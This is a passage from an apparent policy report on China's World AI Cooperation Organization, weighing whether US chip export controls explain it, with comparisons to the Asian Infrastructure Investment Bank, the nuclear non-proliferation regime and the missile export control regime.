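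The roughly two dozen strictly controlled countries were still more likely to join than the rest. Leaving out China, which founded the organisation, about two in five of them joined, compared with roughly one in six of all other UN members. This fits the idea that shared exclusion draws countries together, but it fits equally well with the idea that the United States embargoes its adversaries and those adversaries have good relations with China. Cuba and Iran would probably have signed an agreement like this one even if the United States had never restricted chips.

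Most members are short of compute for reasons other than American law. Lesotho, Togo and Zambia lack the money, electricity and engineers for large data centres, and could not build many even if they were free to import unlimited numbers of Nvidia's best products. WAICO's offer of training and technology addresses these shortages, and would be just as attractive to these governments if China could buy every chip it wanted.

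Three founding members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, came under new licence requirements only with Washington's November 2026 rule, so those restrictions cannot explain why they signed in July. The rule does allow a test that avoids some of the problem with adversaries, because none of the three is under an American arms embargo. If these countries now become more active in WAICO and less active in Western-led bodies, the Chinese argument will have some support from outside China.

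Several members also belong to those Western-led bodies. Kenya was still in the network of AI safety institutes seven months before it signed up to WAICO. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies.

Georgia signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy on 5 September 2024, but the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank shows no Georgian ratification in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Serbia is a member of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists Cameroon as an observer on the committee that drafted the treaty.

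Joining WAICO has not required governments to choose a side. Kenya's two memberships hardly overlap, since WAICO provides training and technology while the other body develops ways of testing models. A conflict would become more likely if WAICO wrote its own testing standards, or if the US government made access to chips depend on staying out of WAICO.

### Whether chip denial explains WAICO

The dates do not correspond well to American tightening. Li made his proposal in the same month that Washington reversed its ban on the H20. The signing came six months after the United States moved to allow H200 sales, and China ratified ten days before the rule on rented chips. If specific restrictions had driven the project, China might have slowed down when they eased in early 2026, but it sped up.

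But founding an international organisation takes years, and governments don't start and stop one with each change in the export rules. Li's proposal also came only three months after the H20 ban, and the ban may have had a lasting effect on Beijing's plans. The timing is therefore evidence against a quick reaction to particular rules, but much weaker evidence on whether the controls as a whole, in force since 2022, made a separate body look worthwhile.

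China's public reasons are mostly about representation. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the proposal as a response to developing countries' call to close the digital divide. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) justifies the quick ratification on the grounds that technology is advancing faster than its governance, that this governance is fragmented, and that developing countries have too little say in it. Officials would stress developing countries' needs whatever their private motives, because they were asking those countries to sign. Li also complained about chip shortages in the speech that proposed WAICO.

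A better clue is that the organisation could do very little about chips. No member other than China makes advanced AI processors, and none of the countries that supply the main chipmaking equipment has joined, so WAICO cannot restore the access that China has lost.

The organisation could help Chinese companies find customers. The controls may have contributed to this indirectly, because a country short of chips will struggle to serve the world's AI users from its own data centres but can give its models away for foreigners to run on their own hardware. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that China means to make open-weight models the global default, especially in developing countries, where cost matters more than small gains on benchmarks. An organisation that trains officials and matches countries with suppliers would suit that strategy.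 The link between scarce chips and open models is an inference, though, and García Herrero gives enough commercial reasons to explain the strategy without it, such as cheap open models taking market share from American companies that charge high prices.

She also sees a weakness in it. When anyone can download a model, nobody can charge much for it, so Chinese developers compete fiercely and earn little. If they run out of money, WAICO will have less to distribute.

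Technology denial played no part in two of China's other new institutions, the mediation organisation and the New Development Bank. SESEC describes another, the World Data Organization, which is based in Beijing and deals with data governance. It pairs Beijing, as the political centre for data, with Shanghai, as the international centre for AI. This looks like a general programme of institution-building that would have included AI even without technology denial.

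No country controls data as tightly as the United States and its allies control chips, though the comparison is imperfect because the United States has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China since 2025. China founded bodies in fields where it faced strong, weak and no denial of access, so chip denial was probably not necessary for WAICO. It may have affected when China proposed the organisation and how willing Beijing was to pay for it.

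### Three readings of the organisation

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions that Beijing builds and leads. He thinks it does not need to replace existing forums, because it can train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards until Chinese practice looks normal, and its members can then promote that practice in more important bodies. Caster fears that governments will come to accept state control of information as a legitimate model. He thinks Europe should worry that Serbia has joined.

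This is a plausible account of how standards spread, and WAICO's role in aligning governance rules gives it some support. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among the organisation's main functions. But WAICO has not issued a standard yet, so Caster argues from China's conduct elsewhere, and he concedes that its bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than impact. His objection also concerns human rights, and a standard that is bad for free expression could still include useful tests for catastrophic risk.

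Blablová describes WAICO as an "institutionalized container" for China's existing bilateral work, such as training and technology projects, and doubts that it is mainly a rule-making body. China gets more partners, a group of states likely to support its positions at the UN, and opportunities for its companies. Norms might still spread, but less through official documents than through the infrastructure and models and how engineers configure them.

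Her reading fits the evidence best, since nearly everything announced so far is aid or business. It is also closer to Caster's than it first appears. Both expect Chinese practice to spread through training and products, and they differ mainly over how deliberate and how worrying that is. The support at the UN may matter less than it seems. Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the General Assembly, but China was already on the winning side of the vote on the scientific panel before WAICO had any members.

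Chinese officials describe the organisation as a complement to the UN. The agreement calls for it to work towards convergence with UN processes, and António Guterres attended the signing. In a speech at the host's conference the next day, he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, according to Xinhua. The speech was a friendly gesture, but it does not put WAICO under UN supervision. His remark about a handful of countries could apply to China as well as to the United States.

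Magliveras is more sceptical of the UN than of WAICO. He points out that the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue cannot produce binding law, and that no UN body is drafting a treaty to regulate AI. If WAICO produced its own rules, he argues, the UN could hardly ignore them. WAICO would then complement the UN by supplying rules that already reflect China's preferences.

China belongs to neither the Global Partnership on AI nor the safety institute network, but WAICO is a parallel institution only to the first. SESEC calls it a counterpart to the partnership, oriented towards developing countries. It is not a parallel to the network because it has no plans to test advanced models. This counts against the Chinese argument that exclusion pushes China to build alternatives to Western-led safety norms, since the network is the body China would most need to copy if that argument were right.

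Founding WAICO has not visibly reduced China's participation elsewhere either. China accepted the incident channel with the United States two months after the signing, and it began refusing military AI texts before anyone proposed WAICO. The organisation had not started work when China accepted the channel, so any competition for diplomats' time and attention would come later.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

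The closest precedent is a development bank. In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to give large developing economies more votes. China's share would rise from just under 4% to about 6%, still small for the world's second-largest economy. The change needed 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 17%, could block it alone. The Obama administration supported the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

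While that reform was stuck, Xi proposed a new bank in October 2013, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). A year later, 21 Asian countries signed a preliminary memorandum. Washington urged its allies to stay away, arguing that the bank might lend with weak environmental and social safeguards. Britain said in March 2015 that it would join anyway. Germany, France and Italy followed within days, and South Korea and Australia soon afterwards. The AIIB opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, but the United States and Japan have never joined.

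The delay at the IMF was probably one of several causes. Asia needed more roads and power stations than existing lenders were paying for, and China had large reserves and construction companies looking for work. The IMF also did a different job from the new bank. It lends to governments in financial trouble, so a larger vote share there would not have financed railways. Still, Chinese officials could point to a promise the old institutions had not kept, which made the new bank easier to defend.

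The IMF reform took effect on 26 January 2016, ten days after the bank opened. This removed a grievance that had helped to create the bank, but China kept the bank because by then it had staff, capital and borrowers. If WAICO becomes as established, looser chip controls would be unlikely to end it.

China stayed in the IMF, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and in the same month it joined the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a London-based lender in which Western governments hold most of the votes. The AIIB also worked with its supposed rivals from the start. It signed a co-financing agreement with the World Bank in 2016 and shared the cost of most of the projects it approved that year with other international lenders. The World Bank's environmental and procurement rules usually applied to the projects it led. In that period, the AIIB spread existing standards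 at least as much as it competed with them.

Western membership helped produce that result. European governments said they were joining partly to influence the bank's rules from inside, and they brought experienced staff and credibility with lenders. But their influence was limited, since China holds over a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. Canada froze its involvement in 2023 after a Canadian executive resigned and alleged that the Communist Party dominated the bank.

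WAICO lacks some of what made this work. Rich countries had a commercial reason to join the AIIB, whose loans would pay for contracts their companies could win. WAICO offers training and Chinese technology, which they don't need. Magliveras expects the EU to stay out because it already has its own AI law, but that doesn't fully explain it, since the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty despite having that law. Because WAICO has no Western members, none of its members has both an advanced AI safety institute and a reason to press for strict testing.

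The kind of exclusion was also different. China already belonged to the IMF and wanted more votes in it. Washington is withholding chips, and no change in any AI body's voting rules would make it sell them. The bank is therefore good evidence that China founds institutions when it has too little say in existing ones, but only indirect evidence of how it responds to being denied technology.

Two banks can lend jointly to a project and remain independent. Similarly, a Chinese institute and a member of the safety institute network could jointly test a model used in several WAICO countries, using agreed methods. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network and could propose such a test. The United States and China would not have to agree on chips first, but the Chinese partner could not be one that foreign institutes avoid because it is on the Entity List.

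## Nuclear non-proliferation: China joined late and India stayed out

China founded its development bank after a dispute about votes, but in the nuclear field other governments withheld the technology itself, first from China and later from India. China denounced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons for about twenty years and then accepted most of them. India has never signed the main treaty, although since 2008 it has followed many of the same rules in return for trade.

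### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They may keep their weapons, but they must not help anyone else get them, and they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, members are supposed to share civil nuclear technology.

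Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet the cut-off date. China qualifies because it first tested a bomb in October 1964. India first tested in May 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

The treaty also restricts trade. Article III.2 forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state outside the five nuclear-weapon states unless the material is under safeguards (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In 1971 a group of supplier countries, which became known as the Zangger Committee, began meeting under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on how to apply this rule.

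### China's refusal

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and to give it a sample bomb. In June 1959 Soviet leaders wrote that they would not send the sample, because it could upset their test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. They withdrew their specialists in the summer of 1960. Chinese scientists carried on alone and code-named their first device 596, after the year and month of the letter.

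Moscow had therefore cited an arms control negotiation as its reason for withholding the technology. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China denounced it as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and ten days after the signing it made the Soviet refusal public. This is the closest historical match for the Chinese argument about chips, because a state that had been denied a technology treated a new rule as part of the denial. China's suspicion was reasonable, since President John F. Kennedy had told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet leader would help limit China's nuclear programme.

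But China would probably have refused the test ban even if the Soviet Union had delivered everything it promised. It was about to test its first bomb above ground, which the treaty prohibited. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, argues that Beijing rejected such agreements mainly because it wanted to develop nuclear weapons without constraints. He cites a count of seven American threats to use nuclear weapons against China in the 1950s. Those threats gave Beijing good reason to refuse.

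Chinese leaders also defended the spread of nuclear weapons in principle. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if every country had nuclear weapons. In a 1963 statement, the government made an exception for "imperialist" countries, whose weapons it considered a danger to peace.

China's conduct changed before its rhetoric did. In 1965, a year after China's first nuclear test, Foreign Minister Chen Yi said it was unrealistic to ask China to help others make atomic bombs, and Beijing reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya over the next few years. Yet in 1968 the *People's Daily* called the NPT "an indenture imposed on non-nuclear states". Under the treaty's definition, China was one of the privileged nuclear states, although it had played no part in the drafting and Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations.

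China denounced the 1963 test ban treaty and never joined it, but it held its last test above ground in 1980 and promised in 1986 not to hold any more. By then it could test underground, so giving up tests above ground restricted it much less than it would have in 1963.

### China joins, 1984–2004

China entered its first serious negotiations on non-proliferation to get nuclear reactors. Deng Xiaoping wanted to quadruple the economy in twenty years, but factories were standing idle for lack of energy. China wanted American nuclear technology, and US law required a cooperation agreement before any company could sell it.

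Talks began in 1981, but Washington suspended them the next year because China would not put its nuclear exports under IAEA safeguards. At the time, Chinese companies were selling unsafeguarded material to Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and India. Medeiros reports that India received 130 to 250 tonnes of Chinese heavy water between 1982 and 1987. Some reactors need heavy water, including the one India had used to make plutonium for its bomb. US intelligence indicated that China had gone further with Pakistan and had probably supplied a basic bomb design.

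The talks resumed in July 1983. China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and promised that safeguards would cover all its nuclear exports. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The two governments signed the cooperation agreement in July 1985. But Congress, worried about Pakistan, required the president to certify China's good conduct before any trade could begin. Ronald Reagan would not certify it, so China still could not buy American reactors after making its first commitments.

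Chinese officials started debating the NPT in about 1987. According to Medeiros, some had noticed that the treaty China opposed on principle would add almost nothing to its obligations, since it had already made most of the same promises. The objections of principle were also getting weaker, because the United States and the Soviet Union were cutting their arsenals and more developing countries were joining the treaty.

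In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and Western governments and Japan reduced their contacts with Beijing. Chinese leaders wanted to end this isolation. In June 1991 France, the other recognised nuclear power still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced that it would join. China announced that it would join too in August, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu. Kaifu was the first G7 leader to visit since the killings, and Japan provided about 70% of China's development aid. China acceded in March 1992, five months before France.

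The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also bans underground nuclear explosions, followed in 1996. China held its last test that July and signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it is not in force.

Disputes about Chinese exports continued after China joined the NPT. In 1995 a subsidiary of China's state nuclear company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are used in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. China's foreign ministry argued that the sale would not have broken any promise, because the magnets were not explicitly on the Zangger Committee's list. The United States held up government-backed loans for American business in China for three months and considered blocking $10 billion in loan guarantees. In May 1996 China promised not to assist any nuclear facility that was not under safeguards.

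The Clinton administration then revived the unused reactor agreement. It asked China to stop helping Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme, cut nuclear cooperation with Iran, pass export control laws and join an international export control body. By the end of 1997 China had agreed to all four. It joined the Zangger Committee and adopted the same control list as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a stricter body that it joined only in May 2004. The reactor agreement took effect in March 1998, almost thirteen years after the two governments signed it.

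One large disagreement remained after China joined the NSG, because China kept building reactors in Pakistan. The group's rules would normally forbid this, but China said that a contract from before 2004 covered the reactors. Other members disputed that claim.

### Explaining the change

Two studies disagree about how much China's thinking changed. In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (January 1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished learning, in which leaders change their beliefs about what makes a country secure, from adaptation, in which they find new tactics for the same goals. He thought adaptation explained most of China's record. China joined agreements that helped its image and placed few limits on its forces.

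Medeiros gives more weight to American diplomacy, which he considers the best single explanation of the major changes between 1980 and 2001. He separates changes that probably would not have happened without the United States from those already under way that American pressure accelerated. The chapter list of his 2007 book, *Reluctant Restraint*, shows that it has much the same plan as the thesis. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of *Reluctant Restraint* also gives US diplomacy a "significant and enduring role".

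China took five main steps, and they differed in what they cost and in what China stood to gain.

| Step | Date | New burden on China | Main incentive at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA membership | Jan 1984 | Promise of safeguards on all nuclear exports | American reactors |
| NPT | Mar 1992 | Very little | Ending the isolation that followed 1989 |
| Signing the full test ban | Sept 1996 | No more nuclear tests | Reputation among states without nuclear weapons |
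| Export laws and Zangger Committee | 1997 | Lost sales to Iran, limits on Pakistan | American reactors and better relations with Washington |
| NSG | May 2004 | Stricter conditions on new customers | A vote on the export rules |

Having the bomb was probably necessary for China to join the NPT, because China could not have entered as a nuclear-weapon state without it. The bomb meant that China would give up little by joining, but China still needed a reason to join, and it stayed out for more than 27 years after its first test.

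China's concern for its image best explains why it joined the NPT. It announced its decision when it most needed to repair its reputation, and to a visitor who could help. In Medeiros's own account, Washington played only a modest part in the decision, although NPT membership was a condition for activating the reactor agreement. Johnston's view fits this decision well, since the treaty did not limit China's arsenal.

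The test ban is a harder case for Johnston's view. China signed it after carrying out only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, even though a ban would leave China with much less data than the United States for designing new weapons. Signing could be a sign of learning, or of a strong wish to avoid blame for wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported. China had also completed a series of tests before signing.

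American pressure and the offer of trade best explain the export rules. Nothing in the NPT required China to stop safeguarded nuclear cooperation with Iran, which was a member in good standing. China gave it up because Washington asked, in the year that President Jiang Zemin was preparing a state visit. Medeiros finds that offers achieved more than threats. From 1990 to 1996 Washington relied mainly on threats and got limited results, whereas the reactor agreement produced commitments in both the 1980s and the late 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because relations were better when Washington was making offers, and the pledge of May 1996 came directly from a threat of sanctions.

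The offer of reactors also gave Washington only limited leverage. China valued American technology highly, but French, German, Japanese and Soviet suppliers were competing for the same Chinese projects. In 1991, when Washington was worried about a reactor that China was building in Algeria, European officials rejected the idea of making nuclear trade depend on China's non-proliferation record.

China's expert community grew more as a result of joining than as the original cause of it. The foreign ministry set up a small disarmament division only in 1982, and none of its experts took part in the first reactor talks. The nuclear ministry, which wanted to export, handled relations with the IAEA. But specialists gained training through years of meetings, and by 1990 Zou Yunhua, a colonel in the Chinese army, was writing that the NPT was flawed but restrained the spread of weapons. Such people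 could explain to their leaders why joining was worthwhile, and they later helped write the export rules. Even weak AI dialogues are valuable for this reason, since they may train the officials that a stronger agreement would need.

One of Medeiros's findings supports the Chinese argument about chips. He concludes that Chinese officials saw some of their non-proliferation pledges as political commitments that depended on relations with Washington. American policies that they thought threatened China's core security, above all missile defence, made them less willing to support arms control. The comparison with chips is loose, because missile defence could weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. China also did not leave the NPT over missile defence.

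### India's test and the suppliers' response

India took part in the NPT negotiations but refused to sign the treaty. It objected that the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else promised never to have any. It also had security concerns about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, met in London the following year to tighten the conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its first guidelines in 1978, according to the group's own history, circulated by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission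 of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The guidelines are not legally binding. Each member applies them through its own laws, and the group decides by consensus.

The suppliers' embargo on India was patchy for many years. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and the United States stopped supplying fuel, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was inactive from 1978 to 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete until the 1990s. In 1992 its members agreed to sell major nuclear items only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, present and future. To qualify, India would have had to open its weapons programme to inspectors. Russia still built two reactors in southern India after that, under an agreement that predated the rule.

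Exclusion slowed India's nuclear power industry. India learned to build its own reactors, but it had little uranium, and by 2008 the reactors were running at only about half their capacity. Exclusion did not stop the weapons programme or persuade India to sign the NPT. India tested five more devices in May 1998.

### The 2008 waiver

The United States changed its approach in July 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to work towards civil nuclear trade. Washington wanted a closer partnership with India, partly because of China's growing power. Moving the NPT's cut-off date to accommodate India would have required an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block. The two governments instead asked the suppliers to exempt India from their rules.

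The members of the NSG granted it on 6 September 2008. The statement by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) notes seven sets of commitments and actions by India:

- separating its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones
- concluding a safeguards agreement with the IAEA for the civilian facilities
- accepting an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites
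- not transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it
- setting up effective national export controls
- matching its control lists to the group's and following the group's guidelines
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and working towards a treaty to end the production of material for bombs

Some of these commitments required little change from India. For example, it had already stopped nuclear testing in 1998. Separating civilian from military reactors required more, because India had to decide which reactors to open to inspectors. It chose 14 of the 22 that were running or under construction and kept the other eight outside safeguards, where they could make material for weapons.

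In return, members could sell India nuclear material, equipment and technology for its safeguarded civilian facilities. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) welcomed the decision because it ended India's long nuclear isolation and what he called the "technology denial regime". Imported uranium raised the output of Indian reactors to nearly 80% of capacity by 2012.

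The waiver needed the agreement of every member. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, because India had not signed the NPT. VOA Tibetan reported that Austria dropped its objection after Indian officials reaffirmed their country's moratorium on nuclear tests. But the final text did not state that trade would end if India tested again, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. It only allowed members to call a meeting if they thought circumstances required one. China could have blocked the waiver, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists it among the governments that adopted the decision by consensus.

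The main argument against the waiver was that it rewarded India for refusing to join the treaty. More than 180 countries had given up nuclear weapons, partly in exchange for civil technology, and India now had both the weapons and the technology. Pakistan wanted the same treatment. Supporters could reply that 34 years of exclusion had not disarmed India, and that the waiver at least put more of its reactors under inspection. That reply is convincing about India, but it does less to answer the worry that other governments would conclude they could refuse the rules and wait for better terms.

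India's opinion of the NPT did not change. The day before the waiver, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative* (2008) repeated India's demand for "universal, non-discriminatory" disarmament. India accepted many of the regime's practical rules but still rejected the treaty's division of countries into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states.

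### India's blocked membership bid

India also wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose rules it follows. The United States announced its support in November 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, and India applied in 2016. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported that members meeting in Seoul that June made no decision on India but agreed to keep discussing how countries outside the NPT might take part.

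The obstacle to India joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is partly legal. One factor members are supposed to consider is whether an applicant belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a regional treaty on nuclear-weapon-free zones or an equivalent agreement. Membership in one of these is not a requirement, so the NSG could admit India without changing any rule. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation nevertheless attributes the failure of both India's and Pakistan's bids to their absence from the NPT.

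The obstacle is also political. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, cites persistent opposition from China and some European states. China once called the NPT an indenture but now uses it to keep India, its rival, out of the group. It says the group should first agree on terms for every country outside the treaty, which would help its ally Pakistan as well as India.

In June 2026, India was still seeking to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments. Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to India's application that month, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

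India can accept this because it already has access to the trade, though it has no vote in the group. The 2008 statement asks the group's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, which is more than other outsiders get. The IAEA document states that countries following the guidelines from outside receive no "rights or privileges" for doing so, and that the group does not check whether they comply.

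### Why the outcomes differed

China and India made much the same complaint about the NPT, so the complaint cannot explain why only China joined. The treaty allowed China to join as one of five recognised nuclear powers, on the same terms as the United States, while India could join only as a country without nuclear weapons.

A country's status under the treaty largely determined what it had to give up by joining. China kept its nuclear weapons when it joined. India would have had to disarm while its neighbours China and, later, Pakistan kept theirs. In the joining model, even generous offers of trade would have been unlikely to outweigh a burden that large.

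Suppliers denied both countries nuclear trade unless they met certain conditions, but only China was initially offered terms it could accept. From 1992, India could have had full nuclear trade by opening all its facilities to inspectors, but it refused for sixteen years. When the suppliers asked for safeguards on its civilian facilities alone, India agreed within about three years of the first American offer. India's objection to the treaty had not changed, so its agreement is better evidence than the comparison with China that the terms mattered. A condition that a state cannot accept has much the same effect as no offer at all. However, the waiver that opened nuclear trade to India also depended on a warmer relationship with Washington, and China has no such relationship over AI.

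Chip controls come with no safety condition that China could meet. If Washington offered one, the nuclear record suggests that China would look closely at whether it treated China as an equal of the United States. The record also suggests that Washington would have to be able to keep its side of the deal, since Congress held up the reactor agreement for more than a decade after China began changing its policies.

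China joined the NPT only after it had nuclear weapons, and while it was still trying to build them it rejected every rule that stood in the way. Its later cooperation is therefore poor evidence of how a state behaves while it still lacks the technology, which seriously limits the comparison. Chinese AI developers are already close to the frontier, so China is nearer to its nuclear position in the 1980s than in 1963. But a country that has tested a bomb keeps the knowledge and needs little more from foreign suppliers. AI developers need more compute for each new generation of models, so the chip controls can keep hurting China long after it has caught up.

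## The missile export regime: China follows rules it did not write

China could already build ballistic missiles when the United States began pressing it to stop selling them. In return for restraint, Washington offered to let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets. China expanded its promises between 1992 and 2002. It eventually copied most of the export rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which it had not helped to found and which later declined to admit it.

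### What the regime restricts

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among supplier countries to limit exports of missiles and missile parts. Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States set it up in April 1987 to keep other countries from getting missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members later extended the rules to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The regime now has 35 members.

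The MTCR describes itself as an "informal political understanding", not a treaty. It has no secretariat and no system for checking whether members comply. Each country applies the guidelines through its own export laws.

The strictest guidelines cover Category I, which includes rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and their major parts, such as engines and guidance sets. Members should refuse almost all of these exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, and should never export a factory for making them. Category II covers less sensitive components, many of which also have civilian uses. Members can export these case by case, unless they think the buyer wants them for weapons of mass destruction.

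Space rockets also fall under Category I, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can deliver a warhead.

The regime lets leading suppliers withhold a technology together, as the chip controls do. Outsiders are also asked to accept rules they did not write, as they are with Western-led AI safety norms. Members get a vote on the rules, shared information about suspicious buyers and, under American law, exemption from some sanctions, but no right to buy missile technology from one another.

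The regime asked China to limit only its missile exports, which was a lighter burden than limiting its own arsenal, but China still had sales to lose. In 1987 it secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 36 intermediate-range missiles for $3 billion or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's 1996 report *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

### The first two bargains, 1991–1994

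The main dispute was over the M-11, a short-range missile that China was selling to Pakistan. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over M-11 technology. It also stopped licensing exports of fast computers to China and of satellites for launch there.

The satellite ban hurt China because it had a growing business launching foreign satellites. Sending an American satellite to a Chinese launch site counted as an export, so Washington could block the launch by refusing a licence. A 1989 agreement had allowed China to launch nine American-built satellites by 1994, at roughly Western prices of $40–50 million each.

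Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing in November 1991 and announced that China intended to observe the MTCR guidelines if Washington lifted the sanctions. Baker understood the promise to cover the M-11 missile. A Chinese spokesman said only that China "may consider" observing the guidelines. Washington asked for something in writing, and in February 1992 China's foreign minister sent a letter, which neither government published. The United States lifted the sanctions in March.

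Even before then, US intelligence reportedly had evidence that China was delivering M-11 guidance units to Pakistan. In November 1992 China delivered 34 complete M-11s, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a report for Congress. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan that September.

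In August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned 11 Chinese aerospace organisations, and the sanctions again mainly affected satellites. China threatened to drop its commitment to the guidelines. American satellite makers lobbied against the sanctions, and their lobbying may have encouraged Beijing to wait.

Thirteen months later, in October 1994, the two governments made a second bargain. China promised in a joint statement not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, and Washington lifted the sanctions. Press reports had put the M-11's range at about 290 km, but a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. Under the "inherently capable" wording, a seller could no longer avoid the rule by quoting a range just below 300 km.

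But the pledge covered only complete missiles, while Washington had imposed both sets of sanctions over components and technology. In June 1995 the press reported that the CIA had found new deliveries of missile parts to Pakistan. China was also reportedly helping Pakistan build a missile factory.

### The 2000 commitment and the 2002 control list

In 1998 the Clinton administration considered a larger offer. According to a leaked memo that Kan describes, the offer would have expanded space cooperation, allowed more satellite launches and supported Chinese membership of the MTCR in return for effective export controls. China said it was "actively studying" whether to join.

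The United States stopped processing satellite launch licences in February 2000. On 21 November China announced that it would not help any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined by the MTCR's payload and range thresholds. It also promised to publish a list of controlled goods, including components. The United States waived sanctions for past Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing the licences. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reproduces both governments' statements.

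When a journalist asked why China did not join the regime whose rules it was adopting, Chinese embassy spokesman Zhang Yuanyuan replied that there was no "rush" and that other countries had drawn up the regime without China (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). China had complained before that the founders had not invited it to help set the guidelines. Its lack of a say may have made membership less attractive, but China still promised to follow much the same rules.

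The bargain lasted less than a year. A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in early 2001, and the United States sanctioned the company on 1 September. Under American law, the sanctions also applied to all Chinese government work on missiles, electronics and space, so they blocked American satellite exports to the whole country for two years.

The governments also disagreed about whether China could still fulfil contracts it had signed before November 2000, which the United States opposed. In October 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell set out what China had to do to regain satellite launches, but some of the requirements were secret (Arms Control Association, 2001).

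China published its missile export regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, just before a senior American official arrived to prepare for a summit. The list closely followed the MTCR's. But the regulations lacked the regime's strong presumption against Category I exports, so Chinese officials had more freedom to approve such exports.

President George W. Bush kept the sanctions in place because his administration doubted that China would enforce the new rules. Just as those sanctions were about to expire in September 2003, Washington imposed new ones over missile sales by NORINCO, a large Chinese arms company. China had carried out the main legal promise of the 2000 bargain, but as of 2015, no president had approved a satellite export for launch in China since 1998.

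### The failed application

China nevertheless tried to join the MTCR. *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, by Kerr and Boese, reports that China began talks with the regime in February 2004. China applied that July. DIIS, a Danish research institute, reports that the regime's representatives were largely satisfied with China's control lists.

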